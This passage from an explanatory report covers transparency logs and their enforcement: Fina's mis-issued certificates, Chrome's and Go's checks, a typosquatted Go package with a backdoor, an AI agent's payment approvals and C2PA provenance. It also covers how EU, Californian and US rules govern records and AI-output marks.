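| The first report to Cloudflare | The report its staff acted on | 30 hours |
| The report its staff acted on | Microsoft starts blocking the certificates | 10½ hours |
| The report its staff acted on | Fina revokes the last certificate | 19½ hours |

Stopping the certificates took less than a day once the right people knew about them. Nearly all of the delay came before that, while the entries were in logs that anyone could read.

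Fina's internal checks had missed the certificates too. In *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Perincic explains on Fina's behalf that staff checked a sample of its certificates that excluded test certificates. Fina counts 13 false certificates because it includes one for 2.2.2.2, which belongs to Oracle. When others searched the logs, they found more faulty Fina certificates, including some for private network addresses.

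The discovery was also lucky. Browsers require proof that a certificate was logged, but most DNS clients, the programs that send lookups to a resolver, don't. If Fina had kept the twelve certificates out of the logs, any such client that trusted Fina would still have accepted them. Perincic acknowledges that Fina had 33 valid, unlogged certificates of another type. An authority that intended to impersonate Cloudflare would presumably have left these twelve out too.

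The certificates were valid for a year. Unmitigated Risk argues that a mandatory short lifetime would have cut the exposure to days. Let's Encrypt's certificates for IP addresses, for example, last about six days. With that lifetime, the certificate that Fina issued on 24 May 2025 and revoked on 4 September would have expired by the end of May. Six days may still be enough for an attacker targeting a particular victim.

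### Monitors that miss certificates

Many website owners rely on a monitoring service, which copies the logs and lets customers search them. If the service misses a certificate, its customers may believe that nobody has impersonated them. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic study of this problem, comparing five services with the data in 88 public logs.

*Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding "watchers" that inspect the monitors. A watcher sends the same search to several monitors and compares the results. If four monitors list a certificate and two don't, the watcher investigates whether those two have a software fault or a wrong setting. A prototype checked six monitors for 52 days. This trial and some follow-up experiments covered 8.26 million certificates for about 6,000 domains and revealed 14 potential faults in the monitors'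 design or software.

A watcher of this kind can't find a certificate that every service misses. The log's proofs don't help either, because they can't show that search results are complete. An owner with a lot to lose should therefore use at least two monitors, or download the logs and search them directly.

### Four conditions for a refusal

Cloudflare is working on getting DNS clients to require proof of logging. A refusal like this works as a control if four conditions hold:

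1. The check stands on the only path to the action. A bank's check does nothing about payments from an account at another bank.
2. It fails closed, which means that it refuses when the proof is missing or invalid. If the bank paid whenever it couldn't reach the log, an attacker could cut the connection.
3. The party it checks can't change its rules, including the rule about which logs count.
4. Someone can act on a bad entry in time. A false entry comes with a perfectly good proof, so the software will accept it, and only a reader of the log can object.

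### Certificates in the browser

Chrome comes close to meeting the first three conditions for websites. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires promises from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days, and from three for a longer one. At least two promises must come from logs with different operators. If a certificate lacks these promises, Chrome blocks the connection and shows a full-page warning, according to *Certificate Transparency*. Log operators could still get around this rule by colluding.

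There are two exceptions. A company's administrator can exempt some certificates on the company's own machines. Chrome also stops requiring the promises if its list of recognised logs is 70 days old, so an attacker who kept a browser from updating for ten weeks would disable the check. Google accepts this because an outdated browser would otherwise reject certificates from newer logs. That seems reasonable, since missing ten weeks of security updates leaves a browser with more serious weaknesses.

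Until recently, authorities could issue unlogged certificates for uses outside the browser. DigiCert's *Logging public TLS/SSL certificates in to public CT logs* shows that its customers could opt out of logging until June 2026. Since 15 June, Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), has required every authority that Chrome trusts to log a website certificate's details before issuing it. The rule also protects programs that trust the same authorities but never check for logging. It doesn't bind authorities that Chrome doesn't trust, such as Fina.

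The planned Merkle tree certificates go further, because a program can't verify one without also verifying that the authority logged it. If DNS clients had accepted only such certificates, Fina would have had to log all twelve before any client would accept them. But clients that trusted Fina would then have accepted the certificates, because Fina did issue them, so Cloudflare would still have needed to read the log to find them.

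### The Go checksum database

Programmers who use the language Go build their software partly from other people's packages. Cox and Valsorda (2019), in *Proposal*, designed a public log of these packages' hashes, the Go checksum database, and a check in the tool that downloads them. When a programmer adds a package, it works roughly like this:

1. The tool downloads the package and hashes it.
2. It asks the database for the logged hash of that version. If nobody has asked for the version before, the database fetches the code itself and logs its hash before answering.
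3. The tool checks an inclusion proof for the entry, and a consistency proof from the last checkpoint it saved.
4. It stops if a proof fails, if the two hashes differ, or if the database can't answer.
5. Otherwise, it saves the hash with the project, so that it can check later downloads without asking the database.

This is stricter than Chrome's rule, because the tool verifies that the entry is in the log. According to the Go Blog, the tool checks both proofs before it saves a hash. Cox and Valsorda insist that the tool stop when the database can't answer, because an attacker could otherwise block the connection and make any code look genuine.

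They also considered having three or five organisations vote on each hash, but rejected this because it would cost more and because an attacker who secretly took over a majority would leave no evidence. With a log, the attacker has to put the false hash where an auditor can find it, or maintain a split view for the victim indefinitely. agwa.name's *Verifying Go Reproducible Builds* reports that Source Spotter has been checking since 2020 that the database never gives two hashes for the same version.

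Programmers can exempt private packages or turn the check off. This doesn't break the third condition, because the check restrains the people who supply the code, not the programmer who downloads it. But software faults can break that condition. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-42501* describes a flaw that let a dishonest download server bypass the check and supply altered versions of Go's own tools.

Cox and Valsorda define correct code as the code that everyone else downloads. Code can meet this definition and still be unsafe, and an attacker took advantage of that. In *Go Supply Chain Attack*, Boychenko (2025) found a package with a name very similar to that of BoltDB, a database package that 8,367 others depend on. The imitation contained a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on any machine that used it.

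Google's mirror, the server from which most programmers download Go packages, stored the imitation in November 2021. The attacker then replaced the version on the code-hosting site GitHub with a clean one. Anyone who reviewed the code on GitHub found nothing wrong, while the mirror kept supplying the malicious version for more than three years. The check passed because everyone got the same malicious code. Valsorda explains that the tool refuses code that changed after the database logged it, so it should have rejected even the clean version.

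Google later removed the package from the mirror and listed it in a vulnerability database, according to *Typosquat Supply Chain Attack Targets Go Developers*. A reviewer could have found the backdoor earlier by examining the mirror's copy instead of GitHub's.

Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) recommends that developers watch the log for new versions of their own packages. They would then see any version that a thief published from their account. Imitation packages are harder to find, because developers have to search for names similar to their own package's, as BoltDB's developers would have had to do.

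| Software | What it refuses | What it still accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | A public certificate without enough promises from recognised logs | A false certificate that the authority logged |
| Go's download tool | Public code that doesn't match a logged hash | Malicious code that matches one |
| Most DNS clients | Nothing for lack of logging | Any false certificate from an authority they trust |

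### An agent's payment

The bank's check meets the first condition only if the firm's AI agent has no other way to pay, such as a company card or an account elsewhere. The bank must also refuse any payment whose proof is missing or lacks countersignatures from enough witnesses.

The third condition is easy to overlook. If the agent's machine can edit the bank's list of approved managers, an intruder can add its own key instead of stealing a manager's. The bank should accept changes to the list only from two named people through a separate channel, and should log those changes too.

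The fourth condition concerns timing. A forged approval appears in the log d minutes after it reaches the vendor. The manager, or a program acting for the manager, reads the log every m minutes and then needs r minutes to reach the bank. In the worst case, the bank hears about the forgery d + m + r minutes after the vendor receives it. If the bank has already sent the money by then, the check provides only a record of the theft.

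| How the firm reads the log | d | m | r | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager reads it every week | 1 minute | 7 days | 4 hours | About 7 days and 4 hours |
| A program checks it, and the manager responds in the morning | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 16 hours | About 16 hours |
| A program checks it, and someone is always on call | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 41 minutes |

The bank can't reasonably hold every payment for a week, but it could hold the first payment to any new account for a day. That would give a firm with automatic alerts time to stop it. The printer, which the firm pays regularly, would still be paid without delay.

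The alerts also have to be rare enough that people read them. A manager who gets a message about every approval will probably fail to keep up, as Cloudflare's staff did. A better system would compare the log with a list of approvals kept on the manager's own device and alert the manager only when the two differ.

| Attacker | What the bank's check does | What reading the log adds |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | Rejects an altered approval | Nothing more |
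| Intruder on the agent's machine | Blocks payments that the manager didn't approve | Helps if the intruder also has the manager's key |
| Dishonest operator | Rejects invented approvals, but the operator can stop payments by withholding proofs | Nothing more |
| Rogue signer | Accepts the forged approval | Lets the manager stop the payment, if the bank holds it long enough |
| Colluding parties | Accepts a forged approval from a rogue signer who works with the operator | Exposes the forgery, unless enough witnesses help to hide it |

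### A platform that accepts only signed media

A social media platform could likewise refuse every picture without a valid C2PA manifest. It controls its own uploads, and users can't edit its list of trusted signers. So it can meet the first three conditions, although a forger can still post elsewhere.

In the earlier example of 1,000 flood pictures, the platform would refuse 880 of the 900 real ones, and 30 of the 50 pictures it accepted would be AI-generated. It could exclude the honestly labelled AI pictures by requiring a manifest from a camera, but a forger with a compromised phone would still get fakes accepted.

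The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Photographers have no public log where they can look for forged signatures, and a false picture can reach millions of people before anyone revokes the certificate. Holding a payment for a day does little harm, but holding a photograph of a flood for a day makes it less useful.

Such a rule makes more sense where the platform knows its contributors and has another way to check. An insurer could automatically accept photographs of damage that come from its own app and send an inspector otherwise. A customer with an old phone would wait longer but could still make a claim.

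### Outages, mistakes and emergency bypasses

A check that fails closed stops genuine actions whenever the log is down. According to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), Chrome requires logs to be available 99% of the time, which permits almost 88 hours of downtime a year. If the bank depended on one such log, payments could stop for that long. If it accepted proofs from any two of four such logs that failed independently, payments would stop for about two minutes a year. Real outages are less independent, because several logs may share software or a cloud provider.

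Collecting the proof in advance also helps. A certificate carries its promises, so Chrome doesn't need to contact a log when someone visits a website. Similarly, the firm could log an approval when the manager signs it, several days before the payment is due.

Mistaken refusals are a slower problem. Suppose the firm makes 20,000 payments a year and a thief attempts two more without a logged approval. If technical faults invalidate the proof for 0.5% of the genuine payments, the bank will refuse 100 genuine payments and the thief's two. About 98% of its refusals will be mistakes, and the staff who handle them may start to approve everything.

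The firm still needs an emergency bypass, because it has to pay wages even if the log is down for a week. But an attacker may find it easier to cause an emergency than to forge an approval. The bypass should therefore require two people, have a spending limit and expire automatically. The bank should also keep its own record of each use and send it to someone who couldn't have authorised the bypass.

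### Who chooses the trusted logs

Whoever sets the list of trusted logs can decide what the check accepts. For certificates, this is mostly Google. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* sets the conditions for joining Chrome's list, and Google can change them. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also recognises the logs on this list and sends new log operators to Google's programme, though Mozilla can still reject a log (Wilson, 2025, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*).

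Other developers used Chrome's list in their own apps to check that certificates had been logged. Google Chrome's *Log Lists* forbids this use and doesn't guarantee that the list will be available. In January 2026, DeBlasio announced in *Upcoming changes for 3p applications relying on Chrome's CT Log Lists* that Google would add no new logs to the copies these apps receive. Because old logs close over time, the apps would eventually reject every new certificate.

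To avoid this, Google added two "mimics" to the frozen lists. A mimic is a pair of keys with no log behind it, and Google published the private keys so that anyone could sign a promise with them. The apps still refuse certificates that lack the promises, but Google Chrome's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome’s CT Log Lists* acknowledges that any certificate can now pass their checks without being in a log. Google Chrome's notice to developers, *If your app relies on a 3rd-party CT enforcement library*, says the software behind these checks no longer offers "any security benefit".

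Google also planned outages of up to four hours between July and November, to alert developers it couldn't otherwise reach. A device maker had already asked for help in *CT V2 log list issue, VERY URGENT* (方一格, 2026), warning that potentially millions of its Android devices might stop working. Many were still in warehouses, where they couldn't receive an update. The devices would skip the check if the list disappeared, so the company asked Google to remove it. Google refused, because removing the list had broken other apps before. In June, 方一格 (2026), in *Freezing log lists and adding mimic logs Requirements*, asked for an exemption from the outages, and Google refused that too.

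Google had first emailed this developer about the change in March 2023. It also had good reason to make it, since it can't protect Chrome's users if it has to avoid any update to the list that might break somebody else's app. Even so, the check in these apps stopped verifying anything, although the software on people's devices hadn't changed.

A list can also be out of date. In January 2026, Andrew Ayer pointed out in the discussion *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* that Chrome still listed a log as usable after its operator, Valsorda, had taken it offline.

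The bank would have the same power over the firms that use its check. It could reduce the risk by treating additions and removals differently. Adding a log creates a new way to get a payment approved, so the bank should announce each addition weeks ahead and let firms object. It may need to remove a dishonest log within hours, so it should always accept enough other logs for payments to continue.

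## What laws and courts require of records

A bank can refuse a payment that lacks a logged approval, but for most records, no one blocks the action if the record is missing. Lawmakers can still require companies to keep records and fine those that don't. Courts get involved later, when two sides dispute what happened and one offers a record as evidence.

The table compares the main rules as they stand in December 2026.

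| Rule | Must a record exist? | Must it resist alteration? | Can an outsider check it? | Is there a penalty if it is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logs | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Article 12 doesn't require it | Authorities can get copies | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, marks on AI output | Yes, since August 2026 for new systems and December 2026 for older ones | As far as technically feasible | Yes, software must be able to detect the mark | The same fines |
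| California, marks on AI output | Yes, for images, video and audio | Yes, as far as technically feasible | Yes, with a free public tool | $5,000 per violation per day |
| California, large platforms | From January 2027, they may not knowingly remove one | Nothing further | Yes, users can inspect it | $5,000 per violation per day |
| US Rule 17a-4, brokers' records | Yes, mostly for three or six years | Yes, with write-once storage or an audit trail | Regulators can demand it immediately | Penalties from the securities regulator |
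| US federal evidence rules | No | No, but a matching hash makes a copy easier to admit | The other side can inspect it before trial | Sometimes, if a party loses it when a lawsuit is likely |

Penalties work best against a dishonest operator, because it can be found and has money to lose. They do little against an intruder or a rogue signer whom nobody can identify.

### Logs of high-risk AI systems

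The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) contains the main logging duty, which requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The most detailed requirements apply to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

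Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the 2024 text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping* gives the same minimum under Article 26 for deployers, the organisations that use the systems.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, mainly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system first sold before its date, including later units of the same model, is exempt until its design changes significantly. A recruitment system launched in November 2027 could therefore run for years without the required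 logs, though one used by a public authority must comply by August 2030.

Article 12 does not mention protecting logs from alteration. A provider could apparently comply by keeping its log in an ordinary file that its own administrators can edit, which would not withstand any of the five attackers. The Act has separate cybersecurity requirements, and the logging standards now close to approval may add some protection.

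The six-month minimum is also short. In the example of the €4,800 payment, the auditor read the entry six months later, when a firm that kept its logs only for the minimum period could already have deleted it. That firm might not have to keep a log at all, since an agent that only pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk.

The Commission's AI Office supervises some systems directly, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For these, it can inspect premises, copy records, and order a company to retain data. A company that refuses to cooperate can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. But a retention order can't restore a deleted log, and an inspector who copies an unprotected log can't tell from the file whether someone edited it earlier.

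### Marks on AI output

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the duty applied from 2 August 2026 to new systems and from 2 December 2026 to those already on the market.

In June, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code with practical steps for complying. Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), expects the code to become an important reference point. But the July regulation states that such codes have limited legal effect and don't create a presumption of compliance, so a provider that follows the code could still be in breach.

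California amended a similar law, the AI Transparency Act, on 30 September 2026. The amended text, published by CalMatters (2026), covers any publicly accessible AI generator, whereas the earlier version covered only those with more than a million monthly users. Each generated image, video or audio file must contain a hidden disclosure of the provider, the system, the time, and whether the system created or altered the content. The provider must also offer a free tool that reads the disclosure. The law doesn't require disclosures in generated text.

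The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". Current technology seems unable to meet that standard, since a screenshot removes a manifest and skilled attackers can remove watermarks. The duty applies only as far as is technically feasible, so a court may have to decide how much failure is excusable.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. One that continued for a year would cost about $1.8 million, which is little for a large AI company. Compliance has been slow. When the duty to offer a detection tool began in August, more than half of the companies in Indicator's survey still had no dedicated public detector.

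A companion law, also published by CalMatters (2026), covers platforms with more than two million monthly users. From 1 January 2027, these platforms must look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, show users whether it identifies the content as AI-generated or captured by a camera, and let users inspect it. Where technically feasible, they may not knowingly strip the data. If a platform offers the data as a download, the format must make the data hard to attach to unrelated content, which is a sensible precaution against copied credentials.

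An analysis by the California State Assembly explains that cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028 must add hidden disclosures by default. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) notes that the law also bars websites that host AI models from distributing generators that don't comply. This makes it harder for a forger to download a generator that adds no mark, but the forger can still use a website outside California's reach.

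### Brokers' records

Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has required brokers to protect electronic records since 1997. The current text, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* (eCFR, 2026), requires brokers to keep business messages and bank statements for three years, and records about the terms of a customer's account for six years after the account closes.

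Until 2023, brokers had to keep electronic records in write-once storage. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) describes the audit-trail alternative they can now choose. The system must log every change and deletion, with the time and, where applicable, the person responsible, and must be able to re-create the original record.

The case for this change was practical. In comments quoted in the Federal Register (2022), the investment company Fidelity wrote that examiners typically asked for data from its ordinary systems because write-once records were hard to search. Another broker, LPL Financial, called the write-once system expensive and used it only to comply with the rule. These are good arguments, since a protected copy doesn't expose tampering if nobody reads it.

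But the broker now runs the system that records its own changes. The rule doesn't require hashes or an outside copy, so an administrator with full control could alter a record and then erase the change from the trail. The SEC also no longer requires an outside party to have access to the records and promise to supply them to regulators. One of the broker's own executives can now make that promise. The audit trail should therefore reveal changes made by someone with ordinary editing access, but it is weak against an intruder with full control, a dishonest broker, or colluding staff. It doesn't address a rogue signer, because the broker would store a forged instruction like any other. A broker could strengthen the trail cheaply by timestamping its hash each day.

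In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms for failing to keep messages in which staff discussed business, many of them on personal phones. Neither write-once storage nor an audit trail would have helped, because the messages never reached the firms' systems.

### Admitting a record and believing it

A US federal judge who admits a record lets the jury consider it but does not rule that it is true. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering the record needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the party claims it is.

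Since December 2017, a party has been able to meet this requirement with a qualified person's written certificate instead of court testimony. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, if the certificate shows that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copies of data, which experts usually verify by comparing hashes. The party must give the other side notice and a fair chance to inspect the record and the certificate.

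Suppose an intruder makes the firm's agent send €9,000 to the intruder's account and writes a log entry saying that the money went to the printer. The firm believes its log and sues the printer in a US court:

1. A technician copies the log and compares the hash of the copy with the hash of the original.
2. The hashes match, and the technician certifies this.
3. The judge admits the copy as evidence.
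4. The printer produces bank statements showing that no money arrived, and the jury rejects the entry.

The technician's certificate was correct because the copy matched the log. The hash would have revealed any change an editor later made to the copy, but it couldn't reveal the intruder's false entry, which was in the log before anyone copied it. It also wouldn't have revealed that a dishonest operator, a rogue signer or colluding parties had falsified the log before it was copied.

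The record also has to satisfy other rules, including the one against hearsay, which generally excludes out-of-court statements used to prove what they assert. This rule covers only statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map marker Google Earth had placed automatically wasn't hearsay, because no person had made the statement. The manager's written approval is a person's statement, so it needs an exception, such as the one for business records. By the court's reasoning, an explanation written by the AI agent may not need one, even though it could easily be the less reliable of the two.

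Proposed Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would partly address this. It would require a machine's output to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony if the same output would count as expert opinion when given by a person. That would probably cover a detector's conclusion that AI made a picture, but not a simple entry recording the time of a payment. Under the usual timetable, the proposal can't take effect before December 2027. The committee responsible also drafted a rule on suspected deepfakes, but decided in 2025 to hold it in reserve.

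Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, courts presume that a timestamp from an officially approved authority gives the right time and that the stamped data hasn't changed. Anyone who disputes either point has to produce evidence. This saves honest parties the cost of an expert, but if a thief stole the authority's key, courts would also presume that the thief's forged timestamps were accurate until someone proved otherwise.

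Federal courts can also act when a record is missing. If a party expected a lawsuit and didn't take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records, the judge can order measures to make up for the harm. But the judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the records before telling the jury to presume that they were unfavourable. A tamper-evident log can help show that entries are missing, but it seldom shows why.

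### Records that outlast their proofs

A law may require a company to keep a record for longer than anyone can verify its signature. If a broker signs a record in December 2026 with an elliptic-curve key and must keep it for six years, somebody may be able to forge that signature well before December 2032. Golaszewski and colleagues found that some signed media already fail validation within months.

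Rule 17a-4 requires an audit trail to maintain "security, signatures, and data" so that records remain authentic and reliable. A regulator could interpret this as a duty to renew ageing signatures, but the rule doesn't explicitly require renewal. A cautious company would list when each proof might fail next to when it is allowed to delete the record, and get a new timestamp before the proof fails.

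The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, unless data-protection law requires earlier deletion. A company that has to erase someone's details could keep the hash of the original entry so that the rest of the log can still be verified.

### Provenance data that identifies people

Mandatory provenance data may expose the people who make a recording. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, quotes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS about a documentary filmmaker whose production software supports C2PA. The software asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. By default, it adds her account details to every file she exports, and she has never opened the settings panel where she could disable this. She films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a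 press freedom organisation, but the file contains her name.

WITNESS also worries that a state could require journalists to register before their work can carry verified credentials, and C2PA wouldn't have to change its standard for this to work. Leaving out names may not protect a photographer, because the times, places and device details in months of published files can together reveal their movements. WITNESS still supports transparency rules for AI, so its objection is mainly to how companies and governments might implement them.

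The usual reply is that a manifest doesn't need to name anyone. C2PA's trust list identifies devices and programs, and an editor can remove an assertion that might endanger a source. Under California's law, a provider's checking tool may display personal information only if the person concerned has expressly consented, after a warning that nobody can retract the information from copies already in circulation. Platforms don't have to keep or display personal information.

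This reply is convincing for a newspaper with a trained picture desk, but less so for the filmmaker. California's limits on checking tools wouldn't stop her software from adding her name, and somebody could read the name with a different tool. She also can't remove information she doesn't know is there. Software makers could prevent most such accidents by leaving identity out unless the user adds it, and by showing them all the provenance data before each export.

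Patterns across many files are harder to hide. Google uses a new key for every photograph, which prevents readers from linking pictures by their keys, but readers can still link them by the times and places recorded in them.

### Mandating an unfinished technology

The main argument for mandates is that they can make a missing record informative. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described the duty on cameras as a way to begin "a paper trail of authenticity". In the earlier example of 900 real and 100 AI-generated flood pictures, 30 of the AI-generated ones had a manifest. The table holds that number at 30 and varies how many of the real pictures have one.

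| Real pictures with a manifest | Pictures without one | Share of those that are AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 950 | 7% |
| 270 (30%) | 700 | 10% |
| 540 (60%) | 430 | 16% |
| 810 (90%) | 160 | 44% |

At 30% coverage, a reader learns nothing from a missing manifest, because 10% of all the pictures are AI-generated anyway. Even at 90%, more than half of the pictures without a manifest are real. California's rule for cameras applies only to devices produced from 2028, so coverage will probably take years to reach 90%. Voluntary adoption has also been slow. The UK government only began testing C2PA credentials on some of its own content in October 2026.

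Mandates also make companies' practices more alike. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* quotes the leaders of the group that drafted the EU code's marking rules as saying these align with California's. A company can then build one system for both markets. Consumer Reports' *California Governor signs key artificial intelligence transparency bill into law* says people need help now because scammers are already using deepfakes.

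The argument against mandates is that they could lock in the faults of current technology. Golaszewski and colleagues advise policymakers to treat C2PA as an emerging technology and want its main faults fixed before any regulation relies on it. Rule 17a-4 shows how long a technical choice can last in law. The SEC meant the 1997 rule to be neutral about technology but wrote it with optical disks in mind, and brokers had to use write-once storage for the next 25 years.

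California has tried to avoid this. Its legislature acknowledged that provenance technology is "still developing", and the law refers to widely adopted standards instead of naming one. Companies can therefore follow each new version without waiting for an amendment. But any faults in those standards also carry over into the law. If a platform found Nikon's signature on the AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane and told users that a camera had captured it, the platform would apparently be complying.

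It is reasonable now to require companies to add provenance data and stop deleting it, as long as disclosing identity stays optional. Much of that data will be useful even if the standards change. But certified validators still accept revoked keys, so it would be premature for a law to make courts or platforms presume that a picture with a valid manifest is genuine.
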